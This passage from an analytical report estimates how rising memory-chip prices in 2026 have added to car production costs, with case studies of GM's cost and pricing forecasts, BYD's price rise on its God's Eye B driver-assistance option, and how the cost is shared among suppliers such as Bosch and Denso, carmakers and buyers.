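Some estimates count only DRAM, while others cover all memory, which should include flash. Flash prices are also rising. In June, Gasgoo cited a forecast based on TrendForce data that the price of single-level cell flash, a durable type that cars use in control units and driver assistance, would rise 70% to 75% in the second half of 2026. By July, TrendForce was forecasting a rise of 120% to 170%, according to The Investor. DRAM-only estimates therefore understate a carmaker's total memory bill by an amount that depends on how many maps, recordings and programs the car stores.

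The choice of car makes a bigger difference. Bouchaud and S put the DRAM in some basic models at less than $10. At five times the old price, such a car would cost at most $40 more to build, while a premium car with $150 of DRAM would cost up to $600 more. An estimate for "electric cars" can also cover models with very different equipment. Internet Info Agency reported in March that overall DRAM prices had risen 180% and that memory had added 1,000 to 3,000 yuan to the cost of an electric or hybrid car. If carmakers bought all their memory at the new price, the memory in those cars must have cost $80 to $240 before the rise. Most of that range is well above the broker's figure for Chinese-built cars, so the March estimate seems to describe well-equipped models.

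Spot prices give the highest estimates. In February, Internet Info Agency put spot prices for automotive-grade memory at 8 to 16 times their 2024 average. If a car's memory cost $70 in 2024, buying all of it at February's spot prices would add $490 to $1,050. A carmaker with a contract at double the 2024 price would pay only $70 more for the same chips.

One claim is that more expensive memory adds as much as $1,470 to the cost of a premium electric car. Its origin is unclear. The sum is about 10,000 yuan, so it may have started as a round number in a Chinese-language source. It is more than twice the top of Deutsche Bank's range for high-end cars, and memory prices would have to rise almost elevenfold to add that much to a car whose memory used to cost $150.

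A car with much more memory could reach that figure, however. At the contract prices given in the previous section for the standard 2-gigabyte DDR5 chip, the cost of 16 gigabytes would have risen by about $350, from about $70 in October 2025 to $416 a year later. The same price rise would add about $1,470 to the cost of a car with 68 gigabytes. Cars use different chips, and few carmakers buy all their memory at the latest price. The claim is therefore believable as a worst case for a flagship model, but it is a poor guide to what the shortage has added to the cost of most premium cars.

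Supplier markups widen the gap further. A Tier-1 supplier that adds a 20% margin to its costs would turn a $200 increase in memory into a $240 increase in the price of the finished unit. The largest estimates include costs other than memory and markups. Wilford's figure of $2,000 to $3,000 per vehicle also covers other chips and components. An executive at this year's Chongqing Auto Forum, quoted by Gasgoo, put the rise in material costs, including battery materials, at 15,000 to 20,000 yuan per car, or more than $2,000. The executive gave the example of a memory chip that had risen from 20 to 100 yuan. Ten such chips would add only 800 yuan, about $115.

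## What did GM say, and how much of it is due to memory?

Memory probably accounts for between a tenth and a quarter of the roughly $2 billion in extra costs that GM expects for 2026. Metals and transport make up most of the rest. In July GM also forecast that its North American prices would rise by about 0.5% this year. It attributed this rise mainly to increases it made in 2025, before automotive memory became much more expensive.

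### GM's cost forecast from January to October

GM publishes a list of assumptions with its annual profit forecast and updates it each quarter. In January 2026, the list included $1 billion to $1.5 billion of added costs from commodities, DRAM and exchange rates, according to AutoInformed. GM therefore already expected in January to pay more for memory. The figures are increases over 2025, so they don't show how much GM spends on memory or metals in total.

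The table follows the forecast through the year. Adjusted profit means earnings before interest and tax, leaving out one-time items.

| Date | Costs included | Expected increase for 2026 | Incurred so far | Forecast of adjusted profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Commodities, DRAM, exchange rates | $1.0–1.5 billion | – | $13–15 billion |
| April 28 | Commodities, logistics, DRAM | $1.5–2.0 billion | – | $13.5–15.5 billion |
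| July 21 | Commodities, logistics, DRAM | $1.5–2.0 billion | about $0.6 billion | $14–16 billion |
| October 20 | Commodities, logistics, DRAM | about $2.0 billion | about $1.3 billion | $14.5–15.5 billion |

In April, Jacobson added $500 million to the forecast, spread about evenly over the remaining three quarters. According to the transcript *General Motors Co ($GM) Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), he did so because GM now expected to pay more for commodities and freight. Chief executive Mary Barra blamed the war in Iran, which had raised the price of oil and therefore the cost of transport and some raw materials. Neither gave memory as a reason for the increase.

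In April, GM also changed which costs it listed in the forecast. It had expected exchange rates to cost it a little in 2026 but now expected them to have no effect, so it dropped them and named logistics instead. The remaining costs must therefore have risen by slightly more than $500 million.

Press reports from that day give different impressions of how much memory mattered. Transport Topics (2026) lists aluminum, steel, transportation and logistics as the costs Jacobson pointed to. Oninvest's *GM beats earnings forecast by 45%*, citing Barron's, says he emphasized a sharp rise in the cost of memory chips. The accounts can both be right, because GM had included higher memory prices in its forecast since January, while the extra metal and freight costs were new.

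In July, Jacobson kept the range at $1.5 billion to $2 billion. GM had incurred about $600 million of these costs in the first half of the year. Jacobson expected more in the second half, mainly because costs would be higher in both quarters instead of just one, but also because some of the increase in DRAM costs would come late in the year. Prices for several commodities had already eased, but they take months to affect GM's results, so Jacobson expected the company to benefit starting in the fourth quarter.

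Instead, prices rose again. Steel, aluminum and logistics had become sharply more expensive in the two months to October 20, Jacobson told analysts, according to KSL. Copper was at a record and hot-rolled steel at a four-year high, both about 50% above their 2025 average, according to AlphaSense's call summary, *General Motors Co Earnings* (2026). GM had incurred another $700 million in costs in the third quarter. If the year's total comes to $2 billion, fourth-quarter costs will also be about $700 million.

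In October, Barra listed memory with logistics and commodities as a source of inflation that GM was facing, according to the Chinese translation of the call in 智通财经's *通用汽车(GM.US)Q3电话会* (2026). But Jacobson attributed the latest increase to metals and transport.

GM also warned of a further $2 billion in costs in 2027 if prices stayed at their recent level. 智通财经 describes this as a year-on-year increase, so added to the $2 billion for 2026, it would put GM's annual costs about $4 billion above 2025. According to AlphaSense, $1 billion to $1.5 billion of the 2027 figure would come from paying the recently increased commodity prices for a full year. The rest is presumably the full-year effect of costs that rose earlier in 2026. GM plans to publish its formal 2027 forecast in January.

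Even GM's October presentation gives no separate figures for the logistics and memory costs included in the $2 billion, as EconoTimes points out. On the July call, Goldman Sachs analyst Mark Delaney asked how well GM could now predict its memory costs, given its new agreement with Micron. Barra replied that GM had similar long-term relationships with Micron and Samsung but hadn't disclosed specific prices. Emmanuel Rosner of Wolfe Research asked whether further DRAM inflation might hurt results in 2027, and Jacobson said GM hadn't quantified the effect.

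### Did GM forecast a price rise of 0.3% or 0.5%?

GM forecast that prices would rise by about 0.5%. Carscoops gave the figure as 0.3% and wrote that GM had earlier expected prices to stay flat or fall by as much as 0.3%. Both statements conflict with GM's forecasts.

In January, GM expected North American pricing to be flat or up by as much as 0.5%, and Jacobson repeated that range in April. In July, GM moved its forecast to the top of that range. This is a much smaller change than a switch from falling prices to rising ones, since GM never forecast lower prices.

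The dollar figures also fit 0.5% better than 0.3%. GM's profits and profit margins for the first three quarters imply that it takes in about $155 billion a year in North America. A 0.5% rise would be worth nearly $800 million and a 0.3% rise about $465 million. Jacobson said in July that higher prices had already brought in $600 million in the first half. For the full-year rise to be only 0.3%, prices in the second half would have had to be lower than a year earlier, but Jacobson was forecasting a smaller gain for those months.

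The source of the 0.3% is unclear. Carscoops describes Jacobson as speaking to Nikkei Asia, so the number may come from a separate conversation or from a misunderstanding of the call. Either way, the figure GM gave its investors is the better one to use.

On a $50,000 vehicle, 0.5% is $250, which is close to what higher memory prices probably add to the cost of an ordinary car. That similarity may help explain why the two seemed connected.

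### Did memory raise GM's prices?

The Carscoops headline said the AI boom was part of the reason GM expected higher prices, and the article attributed the word "chipflation" to GM. On the July call, neither Barra nor Jacobson used that word or linked the company's prices to memory. Jacobson attributed the gain to price increases on 2026 models.

The timing of those increases makes memory an unlikely cause. Jacobson said in July that the gain would shrink in the second half of 2026, because GM would then be comparing its prices with ones that already included the increases. GM must therefore have introduced them in the second half of 2025. Memory prices were rising then, but carmakers had yet to face the largest rises. Automotive memory, which rose later than other kinds, had gone up by only about 70% in the year to January 2026.

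Tariffs were a much larger cost for GM to recover in the summer of 2025. They had reduced its profit by $1.1 billion in the second quarter, and GM expected them to cost $4 billion to $5 billion over the year. Jacobson said GM would offset at least 30% of that through manufacturing changes, cost savings and "consistent pricing", according to Fortune (2025). Consistent pricing doesn't have to mean higher prices, and Jacobson didn't say that tariffs caused the increases on 2026 models. But tariffs are a more plausible reason than memory, because GM was already paying billions of dollars for them when it set those prices.

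In April 2026, GM had just added $500 million to its expected costs, but Jacobson left its price forecast unchanged. If GM had planned to recover that money from buyers, the price forecast should have gone up too. GM planned to cover the extra cost with a better-than-expected first quarter and savings such as delayed hiring. Joe Spak, an analyst at UBS, asked whether GM would have room to raise prices if competitors began to do so to cover their own costs. Jacobson answered that GM's approach had not changed. In a television interview the same day, he said that GM had not added significant price increases, Transport Topics reported.

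GM's explanation doesn't fully account for the timing of the gain from pricing. Morningstar's *GM Earnings* (2026) reports that pricing added $700 million to second-quarter profit compared with a year earlier. If Jacobson's $600 million total for the first half measures the same thing, prices in the first quarter were slightly lower than a year before. Jacobson also didn't include pricing among the things that had improved first-quarter profit. The 2026 models were already on sale in that quarter, so the price increases on them can't be the only reason the gain appeared in the second.

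Smaller discounts are probably part of the answer, because GM's pricing measure counts them as higher prices. Carmakers usually discount a pickup heavily in its last year before a redesign. GM is about to replace its Chevrolet Silverado and GMC Sierra, but Jacobson said in July that the company hadn't needed the usual discounts. Dealers had few trucks to sell early in the year, and demand was strong. GM's incentives in the first half, as a share of the sticker price, were 1.5 to 2 percentage points below the industry average.

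A carmaker could also respond to expensive memory by offering smaller discounts, which would be hard for an outsider to detect. But Barra says GM's incentives have been well below the industry average for more than three years, so they were already low before the memory shortage began.

GM's profit forecast shows that it could afford to absorb the cost. In July, GM (2026) raised the forecast by $500 million, to between $14 billion and $16 billion. By then the company had gained about $600 million from pricing, $500 million from lower warranty costs, $500 million from smaller losses on electric vehicles and $400 million from looser emissions rules, all compared with the first half of 2025. These gains totaled more than three times the $600 million it had lost to commodities, logistics and DRAM. GM can still raise its prices, but it doesn't have to because of memory.

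GM had also raised its profit forecast in April, but that increase is weaker evidence. A Supreme Court ruling on tariffs allowed GM to record $500 million in expected refunds, and without them GM would have left the forecast unchanged.

GM could charge more for the new Silverado and Sierra, which it expected to reach dealers in December. Jacobson said GM would raise prices where it could as it added features, but it hadn't announced prices for the trucks. It will make Super Cruise, its hands-free driving system, standard on the most expensive versions. If those versions cost more than the old ones, buyers will be paying for the added equipment as well as any increase in the price of memory, and the sticker price won't show how much is due to each.

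### How much of the $2 billion can memory explain?

GM delivered 626,000 vehicles in the United States in the first quarter, according to Quartr's *General Motors Company (GM) Q1 2026 earnings summary* (2026), and more than 670,000 in the third. At that rate it will sell about 2.6 million there this year. Dividing GM's $2 billion total by that number gives an upper limit of about $770 on what memory could be adding to the cost of each vehicle.

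But GM also sells vehicles in Canada, Mexico, South America and elsewhere, and the cost forecast covers the whole company. Its North American revenue suggests it sells somewhat more than 3 million vehicles there, at $45,000 to $50,000 each. With other regions included, a rough estimate is 3.5 million. This excludes the cars GM makes with partners in China, because GM reports only its share of the profit from those ventures. Divided among 3.5 million vehicles, the $2 billion is about $570 per vehicle.

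That is well above the $100 to $300 that memory probably adds to the cost of an ordinary car, so memory can't explain most of the total unless GM's vehicles are unusually expensive to equip. The next table starts with the added cost per vehicle and gives the total for 3.5 million vehicles.

| Added memory cost per vehicle | Total if it applied all year | Share of $2 billion | Total if it applied to half the year's vehicles | Share of $2 billion |
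|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $350 million | 18% | $175 million | 9% |
| $200 | $700 million | 35% | $350 million | 18% |
| $300 | $1,050 million | 53% | $525 million | 26% |

The columns for half the year's vehicles are more realistic for 2026 because memory prices rose during the year, carmakers with contracts started paying more later, and Jacobson said that some of GM's DRAM inflation would come in the later months. The middle row gives $350 million, which is a little under a fifth of the total and about 2% of the adjusted profit that GM expects for the year.

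GM's first-half results rule out the highest figure in the table. If memory had added $300 to every vehicle since January, it would have cost GM about $525 million by the end of June. That would leave only $75 million of the $600 million GM reported for those months to cover steel, aluminum, freight and everything else, yet the company was blaming its higher costs on a war and the price of oil.

By the third quarter, memory was probably a larger part of the total. GM's $700 million in extra costs that quarter comes to about $800 per vehicle. If the full memory cost increase of $100 to $300 per vehicle had reached GM by then, memory would account for 13% to 38% of the extra costs.

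GM's forecast also stayed within the same range between April and October, although DRAM contract prices rose to about two and a half times their earlier level over the second and third quarters. If memory had been the largest part of the forecast and GM had been paying market prices, that increase should have pushed the total past $2 billion. Memory must have been a small part of the total, or GM's contracts must have protected the company from much of the rise. In either case, memory's contribution in 2026 would be nearer the bottom of the table than the top.

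Steel shows how metals could account for more. Jacobson said in April that GM buys about a third of its steel at current market prices, a third under contracts that expire within a year and a third under contracts of more than two years. If a vehicle contains $800 worth of steel at 2025 prices, a 50% rise, like the one GM described in October, would add about $130 per vehicle through the steel bought at market prices. That would grow to about $270 once GM had renewed the contracts that expire within a year. Steel could then add as much to GM's costs as memory, before counting aluminum, copper or freight. The delay from contracts also helps explain why GM expects another large increase in 2027.

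These estimates would be too low if GM's vehicles contained much more memory than the average car. Many of them are large and expensive, but the amount of memory depends more on driver assistance than on size, and only a minority of GM's vehicles have Super Cruise. Barra expected a million vehicles on the road to have it by the end of this year and nearly 50% more a year later, an increase of almost 500,000. GM expects the new pickups to add 160,000 Super Cruise sales, so if sales on its other models don't change, it now sells about 340,000 vehicles a year with the system, or about a tenth of its total. Even if memory added $450 to the cost of each of these and $200 to the cost of every other vehicle, the average increase would be only $225.

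GM's forecast may also leave out some of what it spends on memory. The forecast mentions DRAM but not flash, which has also become more expensive. GM buys many electronic units from Tier-1 suppliers, and it hasn't said whether the forecast includes what they add to their prices to cover memory. If the forecast excludes those increases, memory is costing GM more than its share of the $2 billion suggests, and the rest is recorded elsewhere in GM's results.

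The same method gives a rough estimate for next year. If this year's increase applies to only half of GM's 2026 vehicles but all of its 2027 vehicles, memory will add another $175 million to $525 million to GM's costs, even if memory prices don't rise further. That would again be about 9% to 26% of the $2 billion that GM has warned of. The additional trucks with Super Cruise would add only about $50 million, if there are 160,000 of them and each needs $320 more in memory than a truck without the system. The $320 figure is based on the central estimates for ordinary and premium cars.

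## What did BYD raise, and was memory the reason?

On May 1, 2026, BYD raised the price of its optional God's Eye B package from 9,900 to 12,000 yuan, a 21% increase. It did not change the prices of whole cars. Higher memory prices could plausibly explain the entire increase, but BYD hasn't said how much memory the package contains or what it pays for that memory.

### The April notice

BYD published the new price late on April 28, according to Gasgoo's *BYD Announces Price Increase for 'God's Eye' B Option* (2026). The notice covered the lidar version of God's Eye B on some models in the Dynasty, Ocean and Fangchengbao lines. It didn't list the models, so buyers had to check each car's product page. Buyers had two days left to put down a deposit at the old price.

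BYD didn't change the list prices of the cars themselves, according to *Automotive: BYD Officially Announces Price Increase* (2026), so buyers who didn't want the option paid nothing extra. In May, BYD launched the 2026 model of the Seagull, its small electric hatchback. One version cost 78,900 yuan without God's Eye B and 90,900 yuan with it, Internet Info Agency reported. The 2,100-yuan increase in the option's price was 2.7% of the price of that version without it, about twice its share of the price of an average electric or hybrid car in China.

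Later changes are harder to follow because the option doesn't always have its own price. The Seal 08, a large sedan that went on sale in July for 196,900 to 239,900 yuan, has God's Eye B as standard, according to 钛媒体's *比亚迪海豹08上市*. Its list price therefore wouldn't show whether higher memory prices affected what BYD charged for the car. Coverage of the option through November mentions no general increase in BYD's car prices.

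### What the package contains

BYD sells God's Eye in three versions. The table combines Gasgoo's account of the sensors with the processors given in The Paper's *比亚迪辟谣“天神之眼智驾方案更换及停产”* (2026).

| Version | Sensors | Processor | What it can do | Where BYD uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 5 radars, 12 cameras | Nvidia or Horizon Robotics | Highway driving, parking | Standard on its mass-market cars |
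| B | As C, plus one lidar | One Nvidia Orin-X | Adds city streets | Option on most cars, standard on some |
| A | Three lidars | Two Nvidia Orin-X | All of these, with more advanced parking | Yangwang, its luxury brand |

A buyer who moves from C to B mainly gains city driving. On a highway, the system mostly keeps its lane, follows the car in front and changes lanes. In a city it also has to choose lanes and get through junctions, as 新浪汽车's *9.99 万元起！新款海豹 06 上市，天神之眼 B、闪充和云辇-C 都来了* (2026) explains.

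That takes a more powerful computer. The Orin-X in the Seagull can do up to 254 trillion operations a second, according to Electrek (2026). According to ChinaEVHome's *BYD Raises Prices 21.2% on Surging Memory Costs* (2026), it takes a lot of memory to process the lidar's "point cloud", a three-dimensional map of distances that the sensor keeps refreshing, and to run a large AI model that turns sensor data into driving decisions.

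Buyers who choose the 12,000-yuan option on the new Qin PLUS sedan may be paying for memory used in the cockpit as well as for driving. The option also includes DiLink 150, a higher-grade cockpit system, according to 驾驶美学 (2026), in *全新秦PLUS配天神之眼B，10万级智驾够用吗？*. The article is AI-generated, but it cites specifications that BYD published in October.

Caixin reports that a car now has 100 to 200 gigabytes of memory, up from 8 to 12 in the past. The newer range fits a flagship with several processors, or a total that includes flash storage, much better than it fits a Seagull with one Orin-X chip.

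### Does memory explain 2,100 yuan?

BYD said, without giving figures, that memory hardware had become much more expensive worldwide and that it was adjusting the price to protect product quality and the user's experience.

The timing is consistent with memory being the reason. According to TrendForce data cited by Huang in *China's BYD Hikes Driver-Assist System Prices Amid Rising Memory Costs*, the spot price of automotive DDR5 rose by about 300% between September 2025 and the end of January, and by another 50% to 70% by late April. Together, those increases took the price to between six and seven times its September level. A carmaker buying under contract would have paid less than the spot price, but its costs would still have been rising quickly.

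Whether memory explains the size of the increase depends on how much more memory a car needs with B than with C, since most buyers who don't pay for the option get C. The next table uses the method from the section on costs per car. It starts from the October 2025 contract price of standard DDR5, about $4.35 per gigabyte, converts at 7 yuan to the dollar, and assumes that BYD buys all of the extra memory at the new price.

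| Extra memory in B | Cost at the October 2025 price | Added cost if the price triples | Added cost if it quadruples | Added cost if it rises sixfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 GB | 240 yuan | 490 yuan | 730 yuan | 1,220 yuan |
| 16 GB | 490 yuan | 970 yuan | 1,460 yuan | 2,440 yuan |
| 24 GB | 730 yuan | 1,460 yuan | 2,190 yuan | 3,650 yuan |
| 32 GB | 970 yuan | 1,950 yuan | 2,920 yuan | 4,870 yuan |
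| 64 GB | 1,950 yuan | 3,900 yuan | 5,850 yuan | 9,740 yuan |

The 24-gigabyte row is a reasonable guess. It assumes 32 gigabytes for B, the top of the usual range for driver assistance, and 8 gigabytes for C. A fourfold memory price is also reasonable for a company setting its summer prices. Undoing the third quarter's 40% rise in the DDR5 chip's September price gives roughly $34 in mid-year, four times the October 2025 price.

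On those assumptions, memory added 2,190 yuan to the cost of the package, close to the 2,100 yuan BYD added to the price. The evidence isn't precise enough to support so close a match. With 16 gigabytes of extra memory, the added cost would be 1,460 yuan, and with 32 it would be 2,920. BYD also receives only about 1,860 yuan of the price increase, because Chinese retail prices include 13% value-added tax.

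Deutsche Bank's estimates offer a second check. Adding God's Eye B moves a car part of the way from the bank's ordinary group to its high-end automated group, and the bank expected price increases for the two groups to differ by $250 to $300, or 1,750 to 2,100 yuan. The estimates appeared in a report published after BYD's notice and may reflect it, which weakens this check.

William Li, the chief executive of the electric-car maker Nio, gave a higher estimate, saying that more expensive memory adds 3,000 to 5,000 yuan to the cost of a high-end electric car. Other raw materials bring the total increase close to 10,000 yuan, ChinaEVHome reported him as saying. Nio's cars have much more computing power than a BYD with a single Orin-X chip, so a smaller increase at BYD would make sense.

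The cost of memory was therefore large enough to justify the new price. But BYD is a very large buyer and may still have been paying less under contracts at older prices. If it bought half of its memory at the old price, the 24 gigabytes would have added about 1,100 yuan to its costs, and BYD would have kept the other 760 or so as extra margin.

### Other reasons BYD may have had

BYD needed the money. In the first quarter of 2026, its sales fell 30% to about 700,000 vehicles and its net profit fell 55% to 4.1 billion yuan, according to Caixin. That is less than 6,000 yuan of profit per vehicle, even including BYD's other businesses. A cost increase of around 2,000 yuan per vehicle would reduce that profit by about a third.

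Thin margins help explain why BYD passed the higher cost of memory on to customers. A company with fat margins could have absorbed that cost and kept the option at 9,900 yuan to win customers, as BYD had often done with its prices before.

The increase was too small to raise BYD's overall profit much. BYD sold 201,533 cars with driver assistance in August, according to IT之家's *比亚迪：辅助驾驶车型保有量已超372万辆* (2026). If a quarter of them had the option, the higher price brought in about 94 million yuan that month after tax, or 7% of BYD's average monthly profit in the first quarter, before subtracting any increase in what BYD paid for the memory. That also wouldn't cover higher memory costs in BYD's other cars. If those costs rose by about 1,470 yuan for each of the 201,533 cars, the central estimate for a typical Chinese-built car, BYD would have paid close to 300 million yuan more that month.

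Battery materials such as lithium have also become more expensive, and Huang adds that costly oil had raised the price of the chemicals carmakers use. But these costs affect every electric car BYD builds, with or without lidar. If BYD had mainly wanted to recover them, the obvious way would have been to raise the price of the cars themselves, especially models with the largest batteries. BYD could still have used income from the option to offset those costs.

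A better alternative explanation is that 9,900 yuan was too low a price. At that price, 45% of buyers of the Song Ultra EV, an electric SUV launched in late March, chose God's Eye B, according to ChinaEVHome. Buyers have to decide when they order, because BYD won't add the hardware later. In August, 智行汽车's *比原厂选装贵一倍多？民间团队开发出比亚迪天神之眼C升B方案* (2026) reported that an independent team was selling a kit of original BYD parts that upgrades C to B for 26,800 yuan, excluding installation. A small workshop's price is weak evidence of BYD's costs, but it suggests that some owners would have paid more than 9,900 yuan.

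BYD's next move suggests that it wasn't trying to get the most out of each sale. On May 28 it announced that buyers could have God's Eye B on any model, still for 12,000 yuan, with a year of free accident cover. If a car causes an accident while its driver is using the city system properly, BYD pays for repairs, damage to other people's property and injuries. There is no upper limit, and a claim doesn't affect the next year's insurance premium, according to 财经网's *比亚迪率先承诺为城市领航安全兜底* (2026). The higher price may help pay for this cover, but BYD also gave it to existing owners who update their software, including those who had bought the option for 9,900 yuan.

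Other carmakers were also raising prices on the same kind of equipment. Two days after BYD's notice, Changan Nevo announced a 3,000 yuan increase on the lidar version of its Q07 SUV, according to Gasgoo's *Soaring Chip Costs Force Another Automaker to Raise Prices* (2026). A shared cost explains both increases better than BYD deciding that its own option was underpriced, although Changan may also have felt safer raising its price after the market leader did.

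Memory was probably the main reason. BYD's weak profits made the added cost harder to absorb, and strong demand for the option made it easier to pass that cost on to buyers.

### What happened after the increase

The option still cost 12,000 yuan in late November, according to 座舱笔记 (2026) in *比亚迪智驾选装才12000，这是要卷死同行吗？*. This article is also AI-generated, but the price it gives matches reports from August and October.

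Memory kept getting more expensive, and by October the DDR5 chip cost about six times what it had a year earlier. At that price, the 24 gigabytes in the example would add 3,650 yuan to the cost of the package, nearly 1,500 more than in the middle of the year. If BYD were passing on market prices directly, it should have raised the option's price again.

There are several possible reasons why BYD didn't. Its contracts may have protected it from the later increases in memory prices, or it may have accepted a lower margin. Cheaper lidar may also have helped. 逆光狐狸's *比亚迪天神之眼全系标配* (2026), a self-published commentary, says BYD has cut the cost of a lidar unit to between 2,000 and 3,000 yuan, from more than 10,000 previously. A saving of a few hundred yuan on each sensor would offset a good part of the later rise in memory prices.

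The available figures don't show whether the higher price put buyers off. BYD hasn't published the share of customers who choose God's Eye B, and the figures for individual models come from before the increase. Besides the 45% for the Song Ultra EV, ChinaEVHome reports that 85% of the first 11,674 buyers of the Fangchengbao Titanium 7, an SUV, took the top version, which includes the system. That version presumably comes with other equipment too, so some buyers may have chosen it for reasons other than driver assistance.

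BYD's published total of cars with driver assistance rose from 2.85 million at the end of March to more than 4.19 million by mid-November, according to IT之家's *比亚迪辅助驾驶车型保有量超419万辆，天神之眼日数据达2.6亿公里* (2026). That growth doesn't show whether the price increase hurt demand for God's Eye B. The total also includes cars with the standard C version and some with a system from Huawei, so it would have risen even if nobody had ordered God's Eye B.

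Monthly sales have the same problem. BYD sold 176,315 cars with driver assistance in June, according to Gasgoo's *BYD Says Over 3.33 Million Vehicles Now Equipped with Its Driver Assistance* (2026), and about 25,000 more than that in August. The rise could reflect new models, the season or a general recovery in BYD's sales. BYD hasn't published its profit margin on the option either, and its company-wide margin is a poor substitute because the option brings in so little of its revenue.

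The effect was probably greatest on the cheapest cars. The Seagull compares well with its rivals when sold without God's Eye B, but looks less competitive when the option is added, according to 雷科技's *天神之眼涨价、黄仁勋预警！AI巨头挤爆存储供应链，车企智驾急踩刹车？* (2026). The option costs 12,000 yuan, which adds about 15% to the price of the 78,900-yuan version. BYD was also poorly placed to charge more for some of its larger cars. Sales of the Seal 06, a mid-size sedan, had fallen from 27,459 in September 2025 to 10,080 in June 2026. When BYD relaunched the car in August, the most visible change was the lidar on the roof.

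### Why BYD's own processor doesn't replace memory

At the May 28 event, BYD also presented the Xuanji A3, a driving processor it designed itself. Each chip can do more than 700 trillion operations a second, and three together can do more than 2,100 trillion, about eight times as many as one Orin-X. BYD intends the A3 for cars that drive themselves at least some of the time.

BYD's A3 chip has had no effect on the cost of God's Eye B so far. 座舱笔记 credits the chip with keeping the option cheap, but The Paper reported in November that God's Eye B still used an Nvidia processor. BYD said in May that volume production of the A3 had begun. *BYD's 4nm smart-driving chip signals deeper EV supply-chain integration* (Yu, 2026) reports that the first car with the chip will be a model from Denza, BYD's premium brand, in 2027.

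BYD will still have to buy DRAM once its A3 processor is in its cars. The AI model and the incoming sensor data are far too large to fit in the processor, so they sit in separate DRAM chips next to it. Designing a processor doesn't enable BYD to make those chips.

The A3 can replace a processor bought from another company. Chinese carmakers are designing their own processors to rely less on Nvidia and Horizon Robotics, according to *Smart-driving chips* (Liu, 2026). Neither of those suppliers makes memory. The savings can be large. *From Price Shocks to Self-Reliance* (Gasgoo, 2026) reports that a Nio vice president said in June that the company spent $300 million a year on Nvidia chips at its peak. BYD could use savings like these to pay for more expensive memory.

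It may also need much more memory. If BYD gave each A3 as much DRAM as XPeng and Li Auto give their driving chips, a car with three A3s would have 192 gigabytes for driving alone, twelve times Micron's figure for the total in an average car. BYD says its software can get twice as much useful work out of the A3's computing power, which might let it use fewer chips. But to cut its memory bill, BYD would need AI models that take up less memory.

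## Who has paid: suppliers, carmakers or buyers?

Suppliers and carmakers have probably paid most of the extra cost of memory so far. Buyers in China have paid some of it, mainly on cars and options with advanced driver assistance, but many of the price increases there didn't last. New cars in the United States have become slightly more expensive in 2026, mostly for reasons other than memory.

### What decides how much buyers pay

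Pass-through is the share of a cost increase that a company recovers by charging its customers more. If a carmaker's costs rise by $200 per car and it raises its price by $150, its pass-through is 75%.

A carmaker that raises its prices is less likely to lose buyers when its rivals face the same cost and raise theirs too. If the rivals hold their prices, some buyers will switch, depending on how sensitive they are to price.

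Suppose a carmaker sells 100,000 cars a year at $20,000 and earns $2,000 on each before fixed costs such as factories. Higher memory prices then add $200 to the cost of each car. If the carmaker absorbs this, it earns $180 million instead of $200 million. If it raises its price by $200 and its rivals do the same, it might lose 3,000 buyers and earn $194 million. But if its rivals hold their prices and 12,000 buyers leave, it earns only $176 million, less than if it had absorbed the cost. In this example, the 1% price increase pays off only if fewer than 10% of buyers leave.

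To some extent, higher memory prices affect all carmakers. All About Industries quotes the head of intelligent driving at a Chinese carmaker as saying, "If prices go up, they go up for everyone." Wu Yongqiao of Bosch told Yicai Global in November that the big makers of automotive memory charge the same prices worldwide and that nobody can negotiate.

Carmakers don't all use the same amount of memory, and one with a contract from 2025 can hold its prices for months while a rival that buys on the spot market is already losing money. According to All About Industries, many Chinese carmakers hadn't raised prices by early spring because they had such contracts and because the price war in the Chinese car market made any increase risky.

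Contracts also affect which company in the supply chain pays first. A parts supplier that has agreed to a fixed price for its electronic units bears the increase in memory prices until it can renegotiate.

### Parts suppliers

Denso, Japan's largest parts maker, seems to have absorbed some of the higher cost of memory. *Denso sees profits hit by memory costs, seeks price pass-through* (Chiang, 2026) reports that the company's profit fell in the first half of its 2026 financial year, even though revenue grew, because memory and other components had become much more expensive. Denso said it would pass some of the cost on to customers when necessary, so carmakers may later pay part of what Denso paid this year.

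Bosch has given the largest figure of any supplier. Wu estimated that DDR memory had added about €2 billion to Bosch's costs, or roughly 2% of the group's annual sales of around €90 billion. Wu expected the added cost to the Chinese business alone to reach several billion yuan.

Bosch may already have recovered part of the €2 billion from carmakers, so the added cost isn't necessarily a loss. Wu didn't say how much it had recovered, or over what period the cost arose. Bosch also makes household appliances and power tools, so some of the memory may have gone into those instead of cars.

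The €2 billion figure is still plausible for a supplier as large as Bosch. At $200 per car, the central estimate for an ordinary model, it would cover the added memory cost of about 11 million cars, an eighth of the world's annual production.

Bosch also estimated how much more a car will cost to build in 2027 because of dearer memory, circuit boards and ceramic capacitors, the tiny parts that steady the voltage around a chip. Yicai Global reported these ranges:

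| Type of car | Added cost per car in 2027 |
|---|---|
| Petrol car with basic Level 2 driver assistance | 2,000–3,000 yuan |
| Electric car with some advanced driver assistance and a better cockpit | 4,000–8,000 yuan |
| Car with Qualcomm's 8397 cockpit chip and advanced driver assistance | 10,000–20,000 yuan |
| Car with the highest specification of both | 20,000–25,000 yuan |

The lowest range is about $290 to $430, which is probably more than memory has added to the cost of an ordinary car this year. The highest is about $2,900 to $3,600.

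The estimates make more sense if Bosch assumed that carmakers would pay market prices for all their memory in 2027, once their older contracts had run out. The past year's rise in the contract price of standard DDR5 adds about $350 to the cost of 16 gigabytes and about $2,800 to the cost of 128 gigabytes. The $350 is within Bosch's range for a basic petrol car, and the $2,800 is close to its range for the best-equipped cars, even though it leaves out the circuit boards and capacitors.

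Carmakers with longer contracts should pay less than this. Bosch will be asking its customers to pay more, so it also has a commercial reason to prepare them for large increases. Yicai Global cites research from the banks HSBC and UBS that puts the combined effect of lithium, chips and metals at 6,000 to 14,000 yuan for a medium-sized electric car with advanced electronics. Bosch's estimate for a car with some advanced features fits within that total, but most of its estimates for more expensive cars exceed it.

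### Chinese carmakers' profits

Chinese carmakers had little profit to absorb these costs. In the first half of 2026, companies that build complete vehicles in China had a profit margin of 1.5%, the lowest for a first half in ten years. The whole industry had a margin of 3.3% over the first three quarters.

By a rough calculation, the added cost of memory could take up most of the profit on a car at such margins. The average electric or plug-in hybrid car sold for 154,000 yuan in October, or about 136,000 before value-added tax, so a 1.5% margin is about 2,000 yuan. The central estimate of the added memory cost for a typical Chinese-built car is 1,470 yuan, nearly three-quarters of that margin. If carmakers absorbed all of it, their margins would fall by about one percentage point.

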